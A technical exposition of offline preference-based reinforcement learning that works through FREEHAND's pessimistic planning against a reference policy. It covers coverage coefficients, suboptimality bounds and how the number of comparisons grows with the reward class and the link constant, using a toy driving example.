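Both fit the votes on $x$ equally well, and $r_b$ trails by 2 on the single vote for $z$. Without the subtraction, the worst reward of $x$ is 1 and the worst reward of $z$ is 2, so the learner picks $z$. Yet $z$ is the worst of the three drives under $r_b$, and its reward is high only because the overall level of $r_b$ is high. Subtracting the reward of $y$ cancels the overall level of each reward and leaves only the leads over $y$. The smallest lead is 1 for $x$ and −2 for $z$, so the learner picks $x$.

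If the class contained every reward shifted by every constant, the worst reward of each policy would be minus infinity, so the rule without subtraction couldn't rank policies. Bounding the rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ avoids this, but the result depends on how far the bounds allow each candidate reward to shift.

Subtracting the reference term matters only because the minimum is taken over several rewards. Under any single reward, the term is the same for every policy, so it can't change their ranking. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore drops it when defining a set of near-optimal policies under each reward. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps it for the same reason as FREEHAND, because its planner minimises over a confidence set.

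Zhu and colleagues instead remove the free constant by requiring the weights of their linear reward to sum to zero. If each option has its own feature, this makes the average reward of all options zero, which is equivalent to measuring every policy against a reference that picks each option equally often. In the small log, that reference would pick the untested drive $z$ a third of the time. Because $z$ might be very good, the smallest lead of $x$ would be −0.41 instead of 0.38. The pessimistic method would still pick $x$ over the other two drives.

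A worse reference changes the choice. If the reference always produces $z$, then $z$ has a lead of 0 under every reward, while $x$ might trail it by 1.62 and $y$ by 2, so the pessimistic rule picks $z$. The rule departs from its reference only when the log supports doing so, and one vote alongside a hundred votes on a different pair doesn't support leaving $z$ for $x$. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that produced the log, $\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$, as the reference.

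### The coverage coefficient

A guarantee for the learned policy has to take account of how well the log constrains the target policy's lead. Zhan and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient

$$C_r(\mathcal{G},\pi_{\text{tar}},\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}}\right\},$$

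where $e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1) = \big(r^\star(\tau^0)-r^\star(\tau^1)\big)-\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)$ is the amount by which $r$ understates the true reward difference between two trajectories. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ understates the target's lead over the reference. The denominator is the typical size of the error that $r$ makes on pairs like those in the log. The coefficient is therefore large if some candidate reward can be badly wrong about the target while staying nearly right about the logged pairs.

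Suppose that in the small log $\mu_1$ always produces $y$, while $\mu_0$ produces $x$ in 100 of every 101 draws and $z$ in the other one. For the target $x$, the worst candidate is wrong only about $x$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{101/100}$, or about 1. For the target $z$, the worst candidate is wrong only about $z$, which appears in one pair in 101, so the ratio is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10. If the log never contained $z$, the coefficient for $z$ would be infinite.

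The same formula gives another reason to subtract the reference. Without it, the numerator would be the error in the target's reward itself. A candidate equal to the true reward minus a constant makes no error on any logged pair, so the denominator would be zero and the coefficient infinite for every target.

In this example the coefficient is as bad as it can be, because nothing connects the reward of $z$ to the reward of $x$. In general, when the reference is $\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most the square root of the trajectory-level coverage, which is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the log. This holds because an average error is at most the root of the average squared error, and the ratio bounds how much more often the target produces each trajectory than $\mu_0$ does.

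A class with more structure can have a much smaller coefficient. Suppose the reward is linear in the number of hard brakes and the duration, and the reference is always the same ordinary drive. In half of the logged comparisons, the other drive has one hard brake fewer and the same duration. In the other half, it is ten minutes shorter and has the same number of hard brakes. The target drive has one hard brake fewer and is also ten minutes shorter, but it never appears in the log, so its trajectory-level coverage is infinite. Under a linear reward, however, its lead over the reference is the sum of two leads that the log measures directly, and the coefficient is at most 2. For linear rewards in general, let $v$ be the target's average feature vector minus the reference's. Zhan and colleagues show that a version of the coefficient computed on the logged pairs is at most $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1}v}$,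 which is the length of $v$ with more weight on directions that vary little in the log. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the same quantity, so the more general theorem recovers theirs.

### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues assumes the choice model, realizability, and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and it uses the slack from the likelihood argument. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

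$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\widehat\pi) \le C_r(\mathcal{G},\pi_{\text{tar}},\mu_{\text{ref}})\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c'\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c'$ is a universal constant and $\kappa$ is the link constant. To halve the bound, the learner needs about four times as many comparisons. A target whose coefficient is ten times larger, as $z$'s is in the example, needs about a hundred times as many for the same bound.

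The proof is short, because the confidence set has already done the statistical work. Each line below follows from the one before it.

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\widehat\pi)
&= D_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-D_{r^\star}(\widehat\pi) &&(1)\\
&\le D_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}D_r(\widehat\pi) &&(2)\\
&\le D_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}D_r(\pi_{\text{tar}}) &&(3)\\
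&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_{\underline r}(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big] &&(4)\\
&\le C_r\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[e_{\underline r}(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]} &&(5)\\
&\le C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c'\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}} &&(6)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 subtracts the reference's true expected reward from both policies, which leaves their difference unchanged.

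Line 2 is the step that relies on the true reward $r^\star$ being in the set. Because it is, the smallest lead of $\widehat\pi$ over all rewards in the set can't exceed its lead under $r^\star$. If the votes had excluded $r^\star$, the learned policy's true lead could be far below that minimum, and this step would fail.

Line 3 uses the planning rule. The learner chose $\widehat\pi$ to maximize the smallest lead, so the target's smallest lead is no larger than that of $\widehat\pi$.

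In line 4, $\underline r$ is the reward in the set under which the target's lead is smallest, and the two leads are written as averages over trajectories.

Line 5 is the definition of the coverage coefficient, applied to $\underline r$.

Line 6 uses the bound from the likelihood argument, which holds for every reward in the set and so for $\underline r$.

The third line gives concrete bounds for the small log. If $x$ is truly worth 1, its true lead is 1 and its smallest plausible lead is 0.38, so whatever the learner chooses is at most 0.62 worse than $x$. If $z$ is truly worth 2, the same line guarantees only that the choice is at most 4 worse than $z$, though the actual loss from choosing $x$ is 1. The final bound is looser still. With $\kappa$ about 9.5 (one over the sigmoid's slope at a difference of 2), a logarithm of 4 and the constant set to 1, it is 1.9 for the target $x$ and 19 for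 the target $z$. The bound uses the link's smallest slope, even though the slope is much steeper at the true difference between $x$ and $y$.

### Only the target needs coverage

The coverage coefficient depends on the target policy, the reference and the log, but not on the learned policy. The learner's value estimate for the policy it chose can be very wrong as long as it is an underestimate, which the second line of the proof ensures.

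A greedy learner, which maximises the lead under the best-fitting reward $\widehat r$, has no such protection. Its loss against the target splits into three parts. The first is the amount by which $\widehat r$ understates the target's lead. The second is the target's estimated lead minus the chosen policy's, which is never positive because the learner chose the highest estimate. The third is the amount by which $\widehat r$ overstates the chosen policy's lead. To bound the third part, the log would have to cover whichever policy the learner chooses, and the learner tends to choose one whose lead $\widehat r$ overstates. If $z$ is truly worth −2, the overstatement is 4. A greedy learner's guarantee therefore requires coverage of every policy it might choose, while the pessimist's requires coverage of one good policy.

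The learner doesn't have to name that policy in advance. Neither the confidence set nor the planning rule involves the target, and the probability of failure doesn't depend on it either. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound therefore holds for all targets at once:

$$J(\widehat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\left\{J(\pi)-C_r(\mathcal{G},\pi,\mu_{\text{ref}})\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c'\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}\right\}.$$

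The learned policy competes with any policy the log covers well, such as a careful human driver, even if the log covers the optimal policy badly. This guarantee can be weak even when the log covers the target policy. With a coverage coefficient of 10 and a few hundred comparisons, for example, the bound is finite but can exceed the whole range of rewards.

### At least as good as the reference

When the target policy produces exactly the reference distribution, the numerator of the coverage coefficient is zero for every reward. The coefficient is then zero as well, and Theorem 1 reduces to

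$$J(\widehat\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r^\star(\tau)].$$

Except with probability $\delta$, the learned policy does at least as well as the reference, regardless of the log's size. The planning rule picks the policy whose smallest lead over the reference, across all rewards in the set, is largest. A policy that copies the reference has a lead of 0 under every reward, so the learned policy's smallest lead is at least 0. If the true reward is in the set, the learned policy's true lead is also at least 0. For example, if the reference is the driving software that produced the log, the new software is no worse than the old, with the same exception.

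The argument requires that some policy can reproduce the reference. A history-dependent policy can imitate any mixture of older versions of the software, because it can infer from the drive so far how likely each version was to have produced it. But if someone builds the reference only from recordings of days without traffic, no policy can reproduce it, because a policy can't choose the traffic. The learned policy may then do worse than the reference. Theorem 1 still holds for other targets.

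The guarantee also holds when the slack is too large. In the small log, if $y$ is the reference and the learner commits to one drive, its choice changes with the slack as follows.

| Slack | Smallest lead of $x$ | Smallest lead of $z$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.37 | $z$ |
| 4 | 0.38 | −2 | $x$ |
| 12 | −0.04 | −2 | $y$ |

The learner picks $x$ for any slack between about 0.23 and 11. Above that range it returns to the reference and misses an improvement. Below it, the set becomes so narrow that the learner acts almost greedily, and the set may no longer contain the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

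The learner often can't compute the reference's expected reward exactly and has to average over sampled trajectories. In Zhan and colleagues' analysis, using the $N$ logged trajectories for this adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$ to the suboptimality. For a single reward with a range of 4, the average over 100 trajectories is within 0.54 of the true value with 95% probability, and 10,000 trajectories bring this down to 0.054. But the minimisation selects its worst reward after seeing the sample, so a full proof should bound the error for all candidate rewards at once. That would add a term for the size of the class without changing the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. The learned policy is then guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference only up to this sampling error. The published version of the paper suggests drawing about $1/\epsilon^2$ extra trajectories from the reference to make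 the error negligible, which takes more computation but no human judgements.

### A different reason to subtract a reference

A reference term also appears in offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards, where nobody needs it to cancel an unknown constant. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy (the actor) against a critic, a function $f(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each policy $\pi$, the critic minimises

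$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\big((f-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}f)(s,a)\big)^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy that produced the log. The first term compares the estimated value of the actor's choices with that of the logged actions, so minimising it makes the actor look as bad as possible relative to the behaviour policy. The second term penalises inconsistency with the data. It compares $f$ with $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The actor then maximises the first term.

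With unlimited data, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as the behaviour policy for every $\beta\ge 0$, provided the critic class contains the true value function of every policy and the policy class contains the behaviour policy. The critic minimises the sum of two terms, an estimate of the policy's lead over the behaviour policy and a penalty for inconsistency weighted by $\beta$. For the true value function, the penalty is zero and the first term equals the true lead up to a constant factor. The critic's first term therefore can't exceed the true lead, up to that factor. This term is always zero for the behaviour policy, so a policy that maximises this lower bound has a lead of at least zero. With a finite log, the result holds up to an error that vanishes as the log grows, as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than the number of records.

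The earlier method of Xie and colleagues minimises the estimated value of the policy itself, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. With a well-chosen $\beta$, it has comparable guarantees. The subtraction adds protection against a badly chosen $\beta$, which matters because $\beta$ is hard to tune offline. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the relative version beat the behaviour policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range.

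Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance to their own reference term superficial, because they need the term only since votes identify only differences. They are right that the motivations differ. Absolute pessimism is still valid when the log records rewards, whereas FREEHAND without its subtraction can pick the worst drive, as it did with $r_a$ and $r_b$. Even so, the two methods behave similarly. Both do at least as well as their reference over a wide range of settings, and both approach imitation when extremely pessimistic. With $\beta=0$ the critic ignores rewards and transitions, and the actor does best by copying the behaviour policy. With unlimited slack and a class of all rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, a policy's smallest lead in FREEHAND is $-r_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between its trajectories and the reference's, so the learner copies the reference.

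The experiments of Cheng and colleagues also suggest that their method can do worse than the reference policy when no available policy can reproduce it. On logs of human demonstrations for a simulated hand, the method did worse than the behaviour policy even with a well-tuned $\beta$, scoring 53 on the pen-turning task against the demonstrations' 208. They suspect that their policy class doesn't contain the behaviour policy in these cases. Their other baselines also failed to improve on the behaviour policy there, so the failure isn't specific to the reference term.

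### When a small set of candidates isn't enough

The proof of Theorem 1 might suggest that a small confidence set containing the truth always leads to a good policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that this is false for a different kind of candidate. Their learner observes rewards and estimates $Q^\star$, the total future reward of each action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. They construct a problem with only four candidate functions and a log that covers the optimal policy within a factor of 2. The learner still needs at least on the order of

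$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

records to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best. With many states and a tiny gap, this number can be arbitrarily large, although the standard assumptions hold.

FREEHAND avoids this difficulty because, under known dynamics, a candidate reward determines the expected reward of every policy, so the learner can compute any policy's lead over another. A candidate $Q^\star$ determines the value of acting optimally, but other policies can have different values in environments that share the same $Q^\star$. The learner may therefore know $Q^\star$ almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe.

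Liu and colleagues therefore score a policy by its shortfall from the best policy in each plausible environment instead of its lead over a fixed reference. Applied directly to the small log, a rule that minimises the largest shortfall would drive the untested $z$ about 32% of the time, compared with 3% under FREEHAND, because never trying $z$ would leave a shortfall of up to 1.62 if $z$ were the best drive. To discount such possibilities, their method subtracts from the shortfall in each plausible environment a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the candidates about that environment's own best policy. Environments in which $z$ is best would count for less, since the plausible rewards of $z$ range over the full interval from −2 to 2 while those of $x$ lie between 0.38 and 1.67.

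## How does the number of comparisons grow with the reward class?

Theorem 1 bounds the suboptimality for a given number of comparisons. Setting the bound equal to a desired accuracy $\epsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of comparisons that suffices, up to a universal constant:

$$N \approx \frac{C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The richness of the reward class directly affects the logarithm, and also affects the coverage coefficient $C_r$, which takes the worst case over the class. The range of the rewards determines the link constant $\kappa$. For simple classes, the logarithm is usually below a few hundred, while $\kappa^2$ can reach hundreds of millions.

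### Finite and linear classes

A class with $M$ candidate rewards needs at most $M$ brackets, one per candidate, at any precision. With a 5% risk of failure, the logarithm $\ln(M/0.05)$ is 9.9 for a thousand candidates and 16.8 for a million. Increasing the number of candidates a thousandfold therefore requires only about 70% more comparisons.

For a linear class, the proof builds the brackets from a grid of weight vectors. Suppose each trajectory has a vector of $d$ features with length at most $R$, and the weight vectors have length at most $B$. If two weight vectors are at distance $\rho$, the rewards they give to any trajectory differ by at most $R\rho$, so their reward differences for any pair of trajectories differ by at most $2R\rho$. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so their predicted vote shares differ by at most $R\rho/2$.

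For brackets of width $u$, choose $\rho = u/(2R)$, which makes this last difference $u/4$. Then place grid points in the ball of weight vectors so that every vector lies within $\rho$ of one of them. Widening a grid point's predictions by $u/4$ in both directions, for both labels, gives a bracket of width $u$ that contains all its neighbours. A ball of radius $B$ needs at most $(1+2B/\rho)^d$ grid points, so

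$$\log\mathcal{N}(u) \le d\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{4BR}{u}\right).$$

Zhan and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, $d\log(BR/u)$, with a slightly longer proof. With 10 features, $BR=5$ and $u=1/N$, the right-hand side is about 122 for 10,000 comparisons and about 168 for a million. The number of comparisons needed is therefore nearly proportional to the number of features.

### Smooth functions and neural networks

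A designer who doesn't know which formula connects the features to the reward may want to allow every sufficiently smooth function. For example, the reward might depend only on a drive's duration, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. If we divide the interval into $1/u$ pieces, the reward changes by at most $u$ on each piece, so recording whether it rises, falls or stays roughly level on each piece determines it to a precision of order $u$. There are $3^{1/u}$ possible records, so the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to $1/u$.

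With $m$ features there are $u^{-m}$ cells instead of $1/u$. Smoother functions need fewer cells because a polynomial can approximate them over a larger region. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov showed that if the functions have $s$ bounded derivatives, the logarithm of the covering number grows as $u^{-p}$ with $p=m/s$.

Theorem 1 evaluates the logarithm at $u=1/N$, where it is of order $N^p$. The bound on suboptimality is then proportional to $N^{(p-1)/2}$, which shrinks only if $p<1$. A function of one feature with a bounded slope has $p=1$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it, however many comparisons the dataset contains. A function of two features needs more than two bounded derivatives to have $p<1$.

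This limit comes from the proof's choice of bracket width. Brackets of width $u$ can raise the average likelihood ratio over the whole log to $(1+u)^N$, but the slack depends only on its logarithm. In the earlier example, the average is almost 14,000 and its logarithm is only 9.5. In general, the slack becomes $uN+\log(\mathcal{N}(u)/\delta)$. Wider brackets increase the first term and reduce the second, and the two balance at $u=N^{-1/(1+p)}$. The slack per comparison is then of order $N^{-1/(1+p)}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows, for every $p$.

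Finer arguments give still better bounds. For richer classes, Zhan and colleagues refer readers to van de Geer's book *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* (2000), which analyzes maximum likelihood using many bracket widths at once. A coarse bracket is enough to rule out a reward far from the truth, and only rewards close to the truth need fine ones. For $p<2$ the squared prediction error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks as $N^{-2/(2+p)}$, and for $p>2$ the general bound is $N^{-1/p}$. The table shows how many comparisons each argument requires, with $C_r$ and $\kappa$ fixed and logarithmic factors left out.

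| Growth exponent $p$ | Width $1/N$, as in Theorem 1 | Best single width | Many widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear rewards) | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| 1/2 | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ |
| 1 | no guarantee | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
| 3 | no guarantee | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |

The last column would apply to FREEHAND only with a larger slack than Theorem 1 prescribes and a proof that every reward in the confidence set, not just the best-fitting one, satisfies the finer rate. Even then, learning a reward that depends irregularly on many features would require an enormous number of logged comparisons.

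For a neural network of fixed size, the grid argument still works when applied to the network's weights. Each layer can amplify a small change in the weights, so deeper networks need a finer grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, times a factor logarithmic in $N$. For a reward network with a million weights, this is in the millions, so the bound is useless for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Trained networks often predict much better than this bound would imply, because it covers every function the network could represent, and training reaches only some of them.

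One way around this is to fit only a linear layer on the features of a fixed pretrained network, so that the linear bound applies with $d$ equal to the number of features. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) cautions that fitting such a layer doesn't establish realizability, and that the linear bound doesn't automatically cover networks whose features are still being trained. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a neural reward model's estimate converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows.

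### How large the link constant gets

For the sigmoid, the slope at a reward difference $g$ is the probability of one vote times the probability of the other. It is smallest at the largest possible difference, so

$$\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}.$$

| Range of rewards $r_{\max}$ | Votes for the best trajectory over the worst | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
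| 3 | 95% | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million |

A designer can't make $\kappa$ smaller by rescaling the rewards, because the choice model fixes their units. With a reward range of 10, people would pick the worst drive over the best about once in 22,000 votes.

Long trajectories make the problem worse. If each step can add up to 1 to the reward, a drive of 20 steps has a range of 20 and $\kappa$ is about 485 million. Zhan and colleagues point out that comparing single actions can avoid this, because $\kappa$ then depends on the range of the advantage, which is the future reward lost by taking an action instead of the best one. This range can stay small even as the total reward grows with the number of steps. But the raters then have to judge each action by what would follow if the car drove optimally afterwards, which is much harder than judging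 which of two complete drives was better.

### Is the exponential factor real?

One of the two factors of $\kappa$ in the proof is unnecessary. A vote between a very good and a very bad drive reveals little about the size of the gap, but it also has almost no noise, because almost everyone votes the same way. The step from predicted vote shares to rewards accounts for the limited information about the gap but not for the low noise.

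The quantity $b_r$, the average square root of the likelihood ratio, accounts for both. For a pair with reward differences $u$ under $r$ and $v$ under the true reward, define the angle $\alpha_u$ by $\sin^2\alpha_u=\Phi(u)$. Then $b_r=\cos(\alpha_u-\alpha_v)$. For the sigmoid, the angle changes at a rate of half the square root of the slope, which is at least $1/(2\sqrt{\kappa})$. Since $1-\cos\alpha\ge 4\alpha^2/\pi^2$ for angles up to a right angle,

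$$1-b_r \ \ge\ \frac{(u-v)^2}{\pi^2\,\kappa}.$$

The confidence-set argument already bounds the average of $1-b_r$ by a multiple of $\zeta/N$. The squared error in reward differences is therefore at most of order $\kappa\,\zeta/N$, so the number of comparisons grows with $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$. At a range of 10, this reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 4,500. At a range of 1, the two versions need the same number, because the new version's larger constant offsets the gain from the smaller power of $\kappa$.

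For some logs, the remaining factor is unavoidable. If $N$ people vote on a single pair with a true gap $g$, the variance of the estimated gap is about the reciprocal of $N$ times the slope at $g$. At a gap of 10, it takes about 22,000 votes to estimate the gap with a standard deviation of 1. With a few thousand votes, people will probably all agree, and we can't use the log to tell a gap of 10 from one of 12.

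But $\kappa$ is the smallest slope over all possible differences, even if the logged pairs are much closer together. Suppose the log links the worst drive to the best through nine intermediate ones, each better than the last by 1, and divides the $N$ votes equally among the ten neighbouring pairs. The estimate for each link has variance of about $51/N$, so the estimate of the whole gap has variance of about $510/N$. Comparing the two extremes directly gives a variance of $22{,}000/N$, so it needs about 43 times as many votes for the same precision. With links of length 1, the number of votes needed grows with the square of the range instead of exponentially.

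*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds an online algorithm on this idea. They argue that the exponential factor is a real weakness of earlier online algorithms, not just of their analysis, because several of these algorithms always compare new responses with those of a fixed, weaker policy. New responses then win nearly every time, even when they are far from the best, so the votes hardly help the learner improve. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in intervals and uses the policy from one interval as the opponent in the next. Their central lemma is that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its opponent's, the gap in reward between it and the best response is at most $20\,r_{\max}$ times the gap between their probabilities of beating that opponent. They conclude that the number of comparisons grows only polynomially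 with the reward range, although earlier work had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

An offline learner can't choose new comparisons, but whoever assembles the log can choose which trajectories to pair. For neural reward models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* recommends comparing options that are fairly close in reward. Its error bound has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is a predicted preference probability, so the bound gets looser as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

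Research on logistic bandits suggests a further refinement. In these problems an online learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only success or failure, with a probability given by the sigmoid. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives one algorithm whose regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,d\sqrt{T}$, and a second whose regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{T}+\kappa\,d^2,$$

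with logarithmic factors omitted. In the second, $\kappa$ multiplies only a term that hardly grows with $T$. The main tool is self-concordance, a property of the sigmoid that *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) also uses: the slopes at two points a distance $\Delta$ apart differ by a factor of at most $e^\Delta$. Once the learner knows a reward difference to within 0.1, it knows the slope there to within about 11%, and it no longer has to assume the worst slope on the whole range. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) proves a matching lower bound for the long-run regret.

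These results don't transfer directly, because a logistic bandit measures regret in success probability, while FREEHAND measures it in reward. A drive that is 8 better than the reference and one that is 10 better have almost the same probability of winning, so choosing the worse one adds almost nothing to the bandit's regret but loses 2 units of reward. An offline version for trajectories would probably have a main term that depends on the slopes at the logged pairs, and a $\kappa$ term that shrinks as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Theorem 1 doesn't include this refinement.

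A clear preference helps a learner that only has to identify the better option, since the votes quickly establish which one is ahead. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formalises this with a margin condition on comparisons between actions, and notes that a policy can be correct even if the estimated reward is not. Zhan and colleagues similarly show that, for action comparisons, the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$ if the best action always leads the others by a fixed margin. That bound still contains a link constant. When a policy produces a mixture of good and bad trajectories, the sizes of the gaps between them also matter.

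### The linear bound of Zhu, Jiao and Jordan

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound without counting brackets. Their learner is pessimistic over the ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate $\widehat\theta$. The worst value of a linear function over an ellipsoid has a closed form, so the pessimistic score of a policy is

$$\widehat J(\pi) = (\phi_\pi-v)^\top\widehat\theta \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

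Here $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, $f$ is the radius of the ellipsoid, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible when some feature never varies in the log. The first term is the policy's estimated lead over a reference vector $v$, and the second penalizes feature directions that the log hardly measures.

The vector $v$ serves the same purpose as FREEHAND's reference distribution. In an example from the paper, the log only compares actions with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so it can't be used to estimate the first weight. Setting $v=(1,0)$ cancels the first feature, and the penalty for the action with features $(1,1)$ is then at most $f$. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

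When the matrix is invertible without $\lambda$, the suboptimality is at most

$$C\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\sqrt{(\phi_{\text{tar}}-v)^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}(\phi_{\text{tar}}-v)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also prove that this rate is nearly the best possible. Among problems whose last factor is at most $\Lambda$, with more than six features and $n$ at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. This lower bound doesn't contain $\kappa$, so it doesn't show that the exponential factor is necessary.

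For trajectories with known dynamics, they replace each feature vector with its sum over the steps of the trajectory. The possible reward differences then grow with the number of steps $H$, so $\kappa$ should grow exponentially in $H$. The constant printed in their trajectory lemma omits the growing exponential, presumably because of a misprint. It stays between 2 and 3 for any trajectory length and doesn't reduce to their single-decision result at $H=1$, although they state that the lemma does.

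Theorem 1 recovers this guarantee up to logarithmic factors, which are not negligible in practice. With 10 features, $BR=5$, 10,000 comparisons and a 5% risk of failure, the relevant term is about 125 in Theorem 1 and 13 in the linear bound. If the constants are equal, Theorem 1 therefore requires almost ten times as many comparisons.

### What a richer class buys and costs

Suppose again that passengers mind a second hard brake far more than the first. They give a drive a reward of 0 if it has no hard brakes, −0.2 if it has one, and −2 if it has two. One policy always brakes hard once. Another brakes hard twice on 45% of its drives and never on the rest, an average of 0.9 hard brakes per drive. The second policy scores higher under every reward that subtracts a fixed penalty per hard brake. But its true expected reward is −0.9, compared with −0.2 for the first, so a learner limited to such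 rewards loses 0.7, no matter how many comparisons it has. Pessimism doesn't help, because the second policy scores higher under all the plausible rewards.

A class with a separate reward for each number of hard brakes contains the true reward. It has two free parameters instead of one, so the logarithm of the class size roughly doubles. The dataset must also contain enough drives with exactly one hard brake, which the smaller class did not need.

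Enlarging the reward class can increase the number of comparisons needed much more through the coverage coefficient than through the logarithm. A larger class can raise the coefficient but never lower it. In the earlier example with rewards linear in hard brakes and duration, each logged comparison changed only one of the two, and the target drive, which improved on both, had a coefficient of at most 2. Suppose the class gains a third feature, the product of brakes and duration. Two rewards can then match on every logged pair but differ in how much better the drive gets when both improve together. The coefficient becomes infinite, although the logarithm has grown by only about half.

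With the larger class, the learner's confidence set contains rewards under which the target drive is terrible, and more comparisons of the same kind won't remove them. If the log contains drives that improved on both counts, adding the feature takes few extra comparisons. Otherwise, the designer has to either assume that the two effects are additive or give up the guarantee for that target.

### When the class misses the true reward

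Theorem 1 assumes realizability, but its proof survives a small violation. Suppose the class contains a reward $\tilde r$ that is within $\eta$ of the true reward on every trajectory. Under the sigmoid, the average log-likelihood of $\tilde r$ is then at most $\eta^2/2$ per vote below that of the truth. Enlarging the slack by about $N\eta^2$ plus a multiple of $\log(1/\delta)$ keeps $\tilde r$ in the set with high probability. The rest of the proof goes through with $\tilde r$ in place of the true reward in the second line, at an extra cost of $2\eta$. With the sharper treatment of $\kappa$, the result is

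$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\widehat\pi)\ \le\ c\,C_r\sqrt{\kappa\left(\eta^2+\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}\right)}+2\eta$$

for a constant $c$.

As the log grows, the bound approaches $cC_r\sqrt{\kappa}\,\eta+2\eta$ instead of zero. With $\eta=0.1$, a reward range of 3 and a coverage coefficient of 2, this is about 1.1 even if $c=1$, which is more than a third of the range. The bound is much smaller when the target is the reference, because the coverage coefficient is then zero and the learned policy is at most $2\eta$ worse.

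Choosing the slack requires $\eta$, which is usually unknown. With the original slack of 4.1 and $\eta=0.1$, a shortfall of 0.005 per vote can remove $\tilde r$ from the set after about 820 votes, so a larger log can make the learner confident in a wrong reward.

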